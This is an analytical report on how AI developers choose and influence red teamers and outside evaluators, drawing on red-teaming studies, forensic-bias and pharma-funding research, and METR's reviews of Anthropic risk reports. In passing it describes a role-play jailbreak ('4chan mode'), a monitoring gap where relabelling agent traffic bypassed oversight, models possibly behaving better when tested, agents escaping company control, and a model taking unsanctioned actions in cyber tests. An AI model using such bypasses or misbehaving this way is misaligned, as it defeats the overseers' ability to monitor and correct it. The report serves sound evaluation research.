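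*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 online workers in the United States to attack its early models. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful answers, and found that some were particularly effective. If a different 50 workers had made most of the attacks, Anthropic might have formed a rather different picture of its models.

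The study can't show whether the workers' backgrounds had anything to do with it, because Anthropic collected the attacks anonymously. Only 115 workers filled in a survey about themselves. About 82% of them were white, and none were under 25.

The crowd workers also missed some kinds of attack. The models had learned from computer code as well as ordinary text, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful code out of them. Anthropic's own staff found that they could ask the model to play a malevolent character, a trick missing from the workers' attacks. For example, a model asked to enter "4chan mode", named after an internet forum known for offensive posts, would write offensive posts.

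Ganguli and colleagues suggest that more domain experts might have tried to get harmful code. But the instructions could also explain the gap. Workers were asked to get the model to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and few people would think to request a computer virus in response. The researchers considered mentioning code but decided against it because they wanted people to be creative.

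The way workers were paid also encouraged repetitive attacks. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so some saved time by reusing a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. They produced a lot of attacks this way without covering many kinds of harm.

### Making a model misbehave and noticing that it has

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test at Google DeepMind. They had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, each time trying to make it break a particular rule. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target, such as Black women. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and non-members carried out the rest. The researchers then compared how members and non-members judged the conversations.

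| What they measured | Members of the targeted group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Conversations judged to contain hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Conversations judged to contain harmful stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech is too large to attribute to chance. Group membership had no clear effect on whether people could get the chatbot to misbehave, but it did affect whether they thought it had misbehaved. Members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Other people more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had written.

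A team can therefore elicit a harmful answer without recognizing the harm. Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to praise Asian students for being naturally obedient, decides that this is a compliment, and moves on. The tester would not report the answer, so the developer would never learn about it.

The experiment has an important limit as evidence about coverage because participants were assigned a group to target and a rule to break. If they had chosen for themselves, a Black woman and a white man might have tested the chatbot for completely different problems. All the participants also lived in the United States and worked in English.

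### Harms that depend on where people live

Local knowledge seems to matter more when testers can choose their own subjects. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to attack image generators. They modelled their interface on Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge that wasn't aimed at any particular region, and compared the two sets of results.

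The students' requests were more varied in culture and language, and often mixed English with local languages. The students also found harms that didn't fit existing lists, such as pictures that went against religious norms or local customs, or contained ominous symbols. For instance, some participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because of an association between cats and witchcraft, though someone in California would probably have considered it harmless.

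However, the study and the online challenge differed in much more than who the testers were. The study had 524 testers, who submitted 26,139 examples, while the challenge had 104, who submitted 3,025. The study's testers also attended workshops on AI safety, practised writing requests based on local metaphors and symbols, and got regular feedback encouraging them to draw on their own lives. Some of the variety must have come from this coaching, but coaching alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because a tester has to know a custom to notice that a picture violates it.

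For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans consider them inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. The participants used their own experiences of discrimination to find ways of exposing the same prejudice in chatbots. All 20 came from the stigmatised group, so the study can't show what testers from outside it would have missed. The work also caused the participants stress and made some think worse of their own group. At the Indian university where Rastogi and colleagues paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

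Software can vary the perspective while keeping almost everything else the same. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite attacks as if it were a particular person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. These attacks succeeded more often than those from a leading automated method and were about as varied, although the gain depended on the persona. This is some evidence that perspective matters by itself. But the model was only imitating these people, and real ones might have thought of attacks that it didn't produce.

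None of these studies compared a team picked by a developer with one picked by someone else. They make it likely that people with different backgrounds notice different harms, especially harms that depend on culture. They provide much less evidence on whether a more diverse team would find more ways to misuse a model for biology or hacking, where technical skill probably matters more than nationality.

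### What developers report and what outsiders study

Another way to look for narrowing is to compare the subjects that developers write about with those that outsiders pick for themselves. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects:

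- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- worse performance for some groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Each source received a score on seven subjects, from 0 for no mention to 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, and developers scored lower on every subject. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

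The scores exaggerate the difference. Reuel and colleagues found the outside research by searching for papers on these subjects, so papers that didn't cover them were excluded, while developers' reports that didn't cover them scored zero. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, and a developer may have run tests it didn't publish. Finally, the study left out reports by METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute because they deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity, so it can't show that developers cover fewer threats overall.

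The ten interviews with people who work for model developers reveal more about motives. One interviewee said their company played down bias in the current political climate. Another thought companies kept quiet about their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content got more attention, partly because a chatbot that insults people can damage a company's reputation. If developers choose subjects for these reasons, they may well choose outside testers for the same reasons.

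Outsiders who pick their own subjects leave gaps too. They mostly study popular American models, followed by Chinese ones. They also can't measure a model's energy use or find out who labelled its data without information from the developer.

### Ten testers and ten flaws

A team of good testers can still have poor coverage. Suppose a model has ten flaws, one in each of ten fields, such as virology, hacking, law and eating disorders. Each tester has a 60% chance of finding the flaw in their own field and a 5% chance of finding each of the others.

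One developer hires ten testers from only three fields, with four from the first and three from each of the others. Another hires one tester from each field. Each tester has a 0.4 chance of missing a flaw in their own field and a 0.95 chance of missing one in any other field. If testers miss flaws independently, the chance that a whole team misses a flaw is the product of its testers' chances. The first team misses a flaw in a field where it has three testers with probability 0.4³ × 0.95⁷, or about 4%.

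| Team | Chance of finding a flaw in the three favoured fields | Chance of finding a flaw in the other seven | Flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten testers from three fields | 96% to 98% | 40% | 5.7 |
| One tester from each field | 75% | 75% | 7.5 |

The varied team finds almost two more flaws on average, but it has a one-in-four chance of missing any particular flaw, including the one in virology, which the specialised team would almost certainly find.

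The calculation assumes that testers succeed or fail independently, so one virologist's failure makes the next one's no more likely. But real virologists have read the same textbooks and may try the same things. In the extreme case, where everyone from a field finds the same flaws, the specialised team does no better than a team of three and finds 2.9 flaws on average, while the varied team still finds 7.5.

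The result also depends heavily on the 5% figure. If testers instead had a 30% chance of finding flaws outside their own field, both teams would find about 9.8 of the ten, and the developer's choice would hardly matter. The real chance probably varies by subject. In the experiment by Weidinger and colleagues, people attacked a chatbot about as successfully whether or not they belonged to the targeted group. But a lawyer would have very little chance of spotting a dangerous correction to a virology protocol.

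### The testers or the brief

A team can also miss a threat because the developer never asked about it. In their 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm named in the brief altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24. That was almost as much as the effect of a typical change in the model under attack, which was about 1.31. Because the attackers were AI models, the experiment can't show whether changing human testers would matter more or less than changing the brief.

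Weidinger and colleagues offer some evidence from human testers. They used software to sort conversations by topic, including those of their own testers, Anthropic's crowd and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. Their own testers mostly produced conversations about sexism and racism, as their detailed instructions asked. Anthropic's crowd, which had an open brief, tended towards malicious requests, crime and sexual stories. People at DEF CON often sought passwords and personal data, though they were choosing from the organisers' list of tasks.

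The researchers also included real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot had behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into one group, mostly about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 2% of the conversations from each red-teaming exercise. Users may have flagged some of the advice for being useless rather than harmful, and the software may have picked up differences in writing style. Even so, the red teamers seem to have spent little time on the kind of conversation that users flagged most often.

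One reason may be that testers usually imagine a malicious user. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop whose organisers put clinicians and computer scientists in teams of three to five and asked them to look for failures that a well-meaning health worker might run into. The organisers changed the instructions as well as the testers, and both may matter. A doctor told to trick the model into explaining how to poison someone, for example, might never have asked it an ordinary question about a patient's dose.

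Changing the testers without changing their brief can reduce the number of flaws they find. Suppose both teams in the calculation get a brief that covers only the three favoured fields, and they follow it strictly. The specialised team finds an average of 2.9 of the three flaws in those fields. The varied team finds 2.2, because seven of its members are working outside their fields. Neither team finds any of the other seven flaws. A developer that invites a more diverse group but keeps its old list of risks may conclude that diversity doesn't help.

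Outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of narrowing apart. If nobody tests how a model talks to people with eating disorders, the company may have forgotten the subject or failed to find a suitable clinician. Letting someone else choose the testers would fix only the second problem.

### Blind spots under the other three systems

Public authorities have their own preferences. The British and American institutes, for example, emphasise national security. Public authorities also depend on the few places equipped to run tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines three exercises in which government institutes from up to ten members of an international network tested models together. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

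Kenya's institute contributed new tasks to the third exercise on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are risks that matter in its region. Only one other institute outside the leadership added new tasks. But no published document shows Kenya's institute running a model in any of the exercises. The same is true of Canada's, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the group, and Kenya's tasks used scoring tools that others had built. The study can't show that this division of work caused the errors. But Kiswahili speakers had the least control over the scoring program, even though they are more likely than British officials to notice when it marks a dangerous Kiswahili answer as safe.

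The same study looked at 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings between 2022 and 2025, and rated the independence of African participants as high in only two, one from Uganda and one from South Africa. Both measured models' capabilities rather than their safety. Many of the other projects relied on free computing from technology companies or on tests designed abroad. An authority that appoints only testers with their own computers, long-term funding and a record of testing advanced models would exclude most of the groups behind these projects. Its testers might then have much the same backgrounds as the team OpenAI described in 2023.

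Testers chosen by lottery reflect the pool they are drawn from. If the ten testers in the calculation are drawn at random, with all ten fields equally likely, they find about 6.7 flaws on average. A deliberately balanced team finds 7.5, because in a random draw some fields get two or three testers by chance and others get none. If the pool contains only the three favoured fields, randomly drawn testers find about 5.6, slightly fewer than those the developer chooses itself. Separate draws for each field would bring the average back to 7.5, but someone would first have to decide which fields to include.

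Today's pool of testers would probably be lopsided. The experts in red-teaming exercises come mostly from universities and AI companies, according to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), which draws on the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues. An authority could correct this by recruiting clinicians, teachers or social workers into the pool before holding a draw.

Open calls bring in more newcomers, but only those who choose to answer. Anthropic's 324 workers came mainly from a website where anyone could look for small online jobs, and they still left out whole types of attack. Rastogi and colleagues got more varied results by approaching particular universities and working with them for months, rather than relying on people in Ghana to find an open call.

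### Putting catastrophes first

A developer could accept all of this and still defend a narrow team, because skilled testers are scarce and some harms are far worse than others. A model that helps someone start a pandemic could contribute to millions of deaths, while a company can often correct a biased answer within weeks. It makes sense to assign three virologists to pandemic risk before assigning anyone to bias.

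Counting flaws treats them all as equally bad. The calculation supports this argument if each flaw in the three favoured fields does at least four times as much harm as each of the others, because the specialised team then prevents more harm than the varied one. A flaw that could lead to a pandemic would easily meet that threshold.

Independent researchers can study bias with an ordinary account after a model's release, and Reuel and colleagues collected work showing that many do. But these researchers usually can't get a helpful-only model to test for biological weapons risks, so it is reasonable for a developer to use its limited time before release on the dangers that only a few trusted people can examine.

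However, testing after release means that users encounter problems before testers do. If a chatbot has 100 million users and gives one in every 100,000 of them advice that leads to a serious injury, 1,000 people will be seriously injured. That is much less harm than a pandemic would cause, but it is much more likely. A single psychiatrist testing the chatbot before release might have found the problem in a week.

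Testing for catastrophic risks also requires people with varied expertise. A team of only virologists might establish that a model won't explain how to grow a pathogen, but never check whether it would help someone persuade a laboratory worker to hand one over. A fraud investigator would be more likely to think of the second possibility.

The argument also doesn't justify every gap. The employee who told Reuel and colleagues that the company played down bias cited politics as the reason, not a more urgent need to prevent pandemics. A company that leaves out a subject because the results might embarrass it can easily claim later that it was focusing on catastrophes.

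A large developer can also ease this trade-off by adding testers. If the specialised team in the calculation adds one tester from each of the seven neglected fields, it finds 8.7 flaws on average and does slightly better in its favoured fields too. Seven more people would be a small addition for OpenAI, which used more than 400 external testers and experts for GPT-5. A small company that can afford only ten testers has a better excuse for concentrating on the worst dangers, but it could still list the untested fields in its system card so that outside researchers would know where to start.

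## Whether testers chosen and paid by the developer soften their findings

Testing for the right threats does little good if the results never reach anyone who will act on them. For example, a firm might get a model to plan a workable attack on a power grid in six out of ten attempts, while the public reads only that the model "showed some relevant planning ability".

Findings could be softened because the developer hired a firm known for gentle reports, because a stricter firm toned down its report in the hope of another contract, or because the developer's reviewers removed a figure such as "six out of ten" from the report. The developer could also receive a blunt report and release the model without fixing anything, which is no better for people who depend on the grid than a softened finding.

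Each explanation would leave different evidence behind.

| What went wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The developer picked a lenient tester | Testers it passed over judge the same model, or the same transcripts, more harshly |
| The tester held back | The tester's transcripts and notes look worse than the tester's own draft |
| The developer cut the report | The draft is harsher than the published version |
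| The developer ignored the report | The problem is still there after release, and the developer never explains why |

Outsiders rarely see the transcripts, notes or drafts. The rehiring calculation shows why a tester might hold back, and the audits in Gujarat and Italy suggest that auditors respond to who chooses them. But the reforms there mostly changed several things at once. Experiments on expert witnesses come closer to isolating the effect of working for somebody.

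### Expert witnesses who thought they had a side

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert to assess how dangerous an offender is. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard assessment tools. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence.

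The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, enough for the average prosecution expert to give a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. The differences were larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires a lot of judgement, than on a tool based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

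The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so no lawyer had shopped around for a friendly one. Some experts had shifted their own scores toward their assigned side, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* attributes it partly to feeling part of a team and partly to unconsciously giving more weight to evidence that helps the team, neither of which requires dishonesty. If the same thing happens to AI testers, a rule against tying pay to results would not prevent it.

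Experts also seem bad at noticing their own bias. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and say that willpower and introspection can correct it. Even a sincere assurance from red teamers that they did not adjust their tone to please a developer is therefore weak evidence.

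Self-selection may add to the problem. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about cases that could end in a death sentence. Those who strongly opposed the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence, and more likely to turn down such cases altogether. Something similar could happen in AI even if no developer looks for lenient testers. A researcher who thinks nobody should be building these models may refuse to help a company release one, leaving the job to people more comfortable with it.

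There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 0.85 to AI. In a trial, the two sides want opposite answers, and each expert knows which one the client wants. A developer's safety staff may want bad news, because they would rather fix a problem before release than learn of it afterwards. On the other hand, a developer's tester usually has no opponent like the other side's expert, whom a jury can hear.

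How much a tester's allegiance can soften a finding also depends on the type of finding. A jailbreak either works or doesn't, and someone else can try it again, so allegiance has little room to affect the result. It is much harder to judge how likely a model is to undermine its developers' control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and argues that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. A tester who slightly favours the developer could shift such a judgement without writing anything false.

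### Company money in medical research

Medicine has much more data on what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. A 2017 review by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 75 studies comparing industry-funded research with other research. Those studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

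The Cochrane review found that industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, we would expect about 76 of 100 industry-funded studies to have them. It also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-funded studies. This is a sign of softening, because a researcher can report a disappointing result accurately and still write an upbeat conclusion.

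Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both groups took company money, so this gap may be smaller than the one between industry-funded and fully independent trials.

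The drinks industry provides a more extreme example. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The analysis included 35 studies in which researchers gave people a drink or otherwise changed their diet. None of the 16 studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. If funding made no difference, the probability of all seven falling in the second group would be less than 1%.

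These studies compare research chosen by different funders, so they can't prove that the money changed the results. A drug company may pay for large trials mainly when earlier research suggests that a drug works. It may also compare its drug with a weak alternative, or never publish a trial that fails. The Cochrane review found that industry-funded studies were about as rigorous as others on most standard measures, so the choice of what to study and publish is a more likely explanation than sloppy or dishonest research.

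Sponsors also do much of the work themselves. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* had published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data on their own, without the sponsor or a contractor, in only one trial. An AI evaluator that runs its own tests is more independent than most of these academics were, but one that reviews a developer's results is in much the same position.

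Medical research therefore suggests that a developer could get reassuring reports by choosing what to test and which results to publish, without pressuring anyone. It gives less reason to think that an individual tester will lie.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the best public evidence on how a tester writes about a developer that chose it. Anthropic argues in a risk report that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR then criticises the argument. METR takes no payment for such work, so the reviews can show how a tester behaves when it depends on a developer for access, but not when it depends on one for money.

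The reviews are often critical. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR worried that the model might behave better when it noticed someone was testing it. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

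Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered more capable models, including Mythos 5. Anthropic argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

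Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after reading the company's comments but changed no conclusions. A harsh finding still appeared in the review, so testers chosen by developers don't always soften their findings, and developers don't always cut the harsh ones.

About two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. This criticism is more awkward than calling an argument weak, because it suggests that Anthropic may have misjudged whether its models had crossed its own threshold.

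Starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and then agreed that the risk was low. A sceptic could still find this pattern suspicious. It looks a little like industry-funded studies whose conclusions are more favourable than their results, and a tester that wanted to seem tough without hurting the developer might write this way.

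But an honest tester would write the same thing if the risk really was low and the company had argued badly that it was. METR also gives reasons for agreeing, such as the limits of what the models can do, and readers can judge those reasons for themselves. A review of a model that METR considers dangerous will be a better test of whether it is willing to disagree with a company's conclusion.

### What the public could not read

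Anthropic made no changes to the October review, but it had already withheld material from its own public report. Some of the withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were able to tell readers this, but readers can't see the examples and so can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is.

Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could again at least tell readers that they were seeing only part of the evidence.

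METR published two reviews of Anthropic's March report, one of the original draft and one of the revised version, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended that people read the first review. Readers can compare the two to check whether METR softened its findings after talking to Anthropic, which few testers let them do. METR also disclosed that it had seen five passages that Anthropic intended to keep out of the public report.

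The best evidence of what METR decided not to write comes from METR itself, because the two reviews can't show it. For its Frontier Risk Report, four companies let METR examine the risk that AI agents inside them could escape the companies' control. METR acknowledges making concessions because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. It offered them a way to leave the exercise quietly, contested few redactions, and dropped some unflattering claims.

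Here the tester itself describes holding back. It is hard to say how serious this was, because a dropped claim might concern a major risk or just an embarrassing detail. METR also says that, apart from the exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the option for a company to leave without the public finding out is worrying even if none used it. If the company with the worst results left this way, the companies that stayed would look better than the industry as a whole.

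METR had reason to accept these terms, since the companies weren't legally required to take part and there might have been no report without concessions. The public learned more than it would have without a report, but it can't tell how much it missed.

METR is also an unusual tester because it has other sources of money, publishes under its own name, and is prominent enough that a developer would attract attention by dropping it. Most of the individual experts whom OpenAI pays have none of these advantages, and their reports stay inside the company. If they soften their findings more than METR does, the public has almost no way to find out.

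### Friends, tokens and grants

Gyges thinks METR is far too close to Anthropic to check it. Besides the social ties that METR has disclosed, Gyges objects to three other things:

- **Free use of models.** Gyges estimates that the free tokens (units of model use) that METR gets from AI companies are worth millions of dollars. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of reselling them, but considers them a form of payment.
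- **Grants.** Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the organisation that METR grew out of. METR later received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had paid for. A former head of Coefficient Giving now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
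- **Size.** METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands of people.

Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the RAND money for METR, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This is a good idea, because METR's critics would have more reason to trust the firm's account of these ties than METR's own.

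The ties would matter even if everyone at METR were scrupulous, because the experiment on expert witnesses suggests that people can favour their own side without meaning to. Those experts had no old friendships with the lawyers. A tester who shares an office building with a company's staff may feel much more strongly that they are on the same team.

Gyges argues from motives and doesn't identify any finding that METR softened. METR later said that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate", which doesn't sound like softened criticism. Friendship can also make testers more candid, because they trust their friends not to take offence. METR's small size is a different problem, since a team that is too small will probably miss things rather than describe them too gently.

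The complaint about tokens applies to almost any outside tester, because testing a model requires using it, and a large evaluation can be expensive. A developer could give the tokens to a common fund to distribute, so that no tester owed its supply to the company it was testing.

### People who lost their access or their jobs

Testers might also hold back because they have seen what happened to a tester who didn't. The best-known account is from Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022 and described the experience on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* in November 2023.

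Labenz spent about two months on the testing and came to think the red teaming fell well short of what such a powerful model needed. After asking some people in AI safety for advice, Labenz took these worries to a member of OpenAI's board. According to Labenz, the board member later reported hearing that Labenz had been indiscreet, and OpenAI ended Labenz's part in the programme.

OpenAI thanks Labenz by name, along with its other expert testers, in its report on GPT-4, but doesn't mention his removal. The company may have had a fair complaint, since Labenz had discussed a secret model with outsiders. He later formed a higher opinion of OpenAI's caution, after learning about safety work the testers hadn't known about. Still, other testers could easily conclude that it was safer to report jailbreaks than to criticise the testing. The episode is four years old, and OpenAI's arrangements with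 outsiders are now much more formal.

In a newer dispute, OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had "parted ways" with three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

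The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

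OpenAI has not explained publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke by sharing it, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee might break a real confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Any company that works with outside evaluators needs some rules about what its staff may tell them.

The dismissals matter for outside testing whichever account is correct. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who has read about Korbak may give METR a shorter answer next time, or ask a lawyer first. METR could then write an honest report that is too mild because nobody told it about the worst problem. Comparing METR's notes with its report would not reveal the omission, because the information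 would be missing from both.

A company could make staff less afraid to talk to evaluators by giving them a written list of what they may say and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. It would also help if an evaluator could report that employees had become less willing to talk.

### Whether developers act on what they hear

In August 2026, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts to give to METR, an outside tester, it found a set that its July review of cyber tests had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that they included a fourth break-in, from January, in addition to the three incidents it had already disclosed.

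Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. It scanned them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as bad as the four. METR prompted this without writing anything. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had to hand over its files to somebody else.

OpenAI also seems to have responded to criticism. When METR and Redwood Research began testing its monitoring system, the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests the testing helped, though OpenAI may already have been planning the change.

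These are cases that the companies or the testers chose to publicise. A developer that ignores a finding has no reason to announce it, and a tester under a confidentiality agreement may not be able to disclose it. If developers published their responses to outsiders' recommendations after every campaign, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss experiment, readers could see which ones they had ignored.

### Giving the same model to testers with different employers

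No well-known experiment like the one by Murrie and colleagues has had people with different employers assess the same AI model under the same conditions. A loose parallel came on 23 October 2026, when Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour in the institute's cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

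Anthropic and the institute, a public authority, both described the same model's behaviour. But Anthropic's own staff wrote its analysis, so comparing the two accounts can't show how outsiders hired by Anthropic would have described the behaviour. The institute also had its own reputation to consider, because the incident happened during its testing.

A finding can weaken in different ways, and a proper experiment would need to separate them. To test whether testers hold back, researchers could recruit qualified people and randomly assign half to work for a developer and half to work for a public authority. Everyone would read the same 50 transcripts of a model answering dangerous questions, rate how much each answer would help an attacker, and write a short report. A consistent difference between the groups would then have to come from whom they were working for. The contracts could be real,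 so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

The study would need about 23 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the biggest one among the expert witnesses, and about 64 per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. There are too few evaluation organisations for this, but there are probably enough individual testers, since OpenAI used more than 400 external testers and experts on GPT-5 alone.

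Testing whether developers pick lenient testers would take a different study design. A developer could choose three teams from a list of twelve, and the researchers could draw three more at random from the remaining nine. All six teams would get the same model, brief, access and time. Judges who didn't know how each team was chosen would then compare the reports. A study of six teams could detect only a large difference, so several developers would have to repeat it.

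To measure how much developers cut, a university could collect a sealed copy of each team's draft before the developer saw it. The university could later count the findings that had disappeared or become vaguer, and ask an expert with the right clearance whether each change had protected a real secret. A year later, it could check which of the reported problems the developer had fixed.

Most of this research would need developers' consent, and the ones with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer. Volunteers would also know that someone was watching how they chose testers and edited reports, so they might behave better than usual. The transcript experiment avoids much of this difficulty because a foundation could use answers from a model whose weights anyone can download. It would need a developer only to act as the employer for half of the testers.

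## How much the choice of tester matters beside access, funding and publication

An honest tester can report only what the developer lets it see. In March 2026, a METR employee testing Anthropic's monitoring found that part of the system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic, which then bypassed monitoring entirely. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's view that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Even a fully independent tester would have missed this weakness with access only to a chat window.

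### The view that selection is secondary

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets them examine the whole model and retrain it. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. The researchers think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but suggest white-box access when a model is far more capable than earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the results.

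A different kind of tester doesn't automatically get better access. Apollo, a private organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a public one, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that Apollo, METR and the American government's CAISI all lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests. But all these testers worked by agreement with the developers, so these cases don't show how much access a tester with a legal right to it would get.

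A rough calculation shows how access and publication limit what a better tester can achieve. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and the public will learn about it only if the tester finds it, reports it plainly and gets the report published. Suppose also that any tester has a 10% chance of finding the flaw with shallow access and a 50% chance with deep access. A tester picked by the developer has a 70% chance of reporting it plainly, and one drawn by lottery has a 95% chance. If the developer can veto the report, it has a 20% chance of being published. Multiplying these chances gives the following results.

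| Terms | Public learns of the flaw, tester picked by the developer | Public learns of the flaw, tester drawn by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow access, developer can veto | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Deep access, developer can veto | 7% | 9.5% |
| Shallow access, no veto | 7% | 9.5% |
| Deep access, no veto | 35% | 47.5% |

With these invented numbers, choosing testers by lottery adds half a percentage point under the worst terms of access, funding and publication, and 12.5 points under the best. The choice of tester matters more as the other terms improve, so it makes little sense to start with it.

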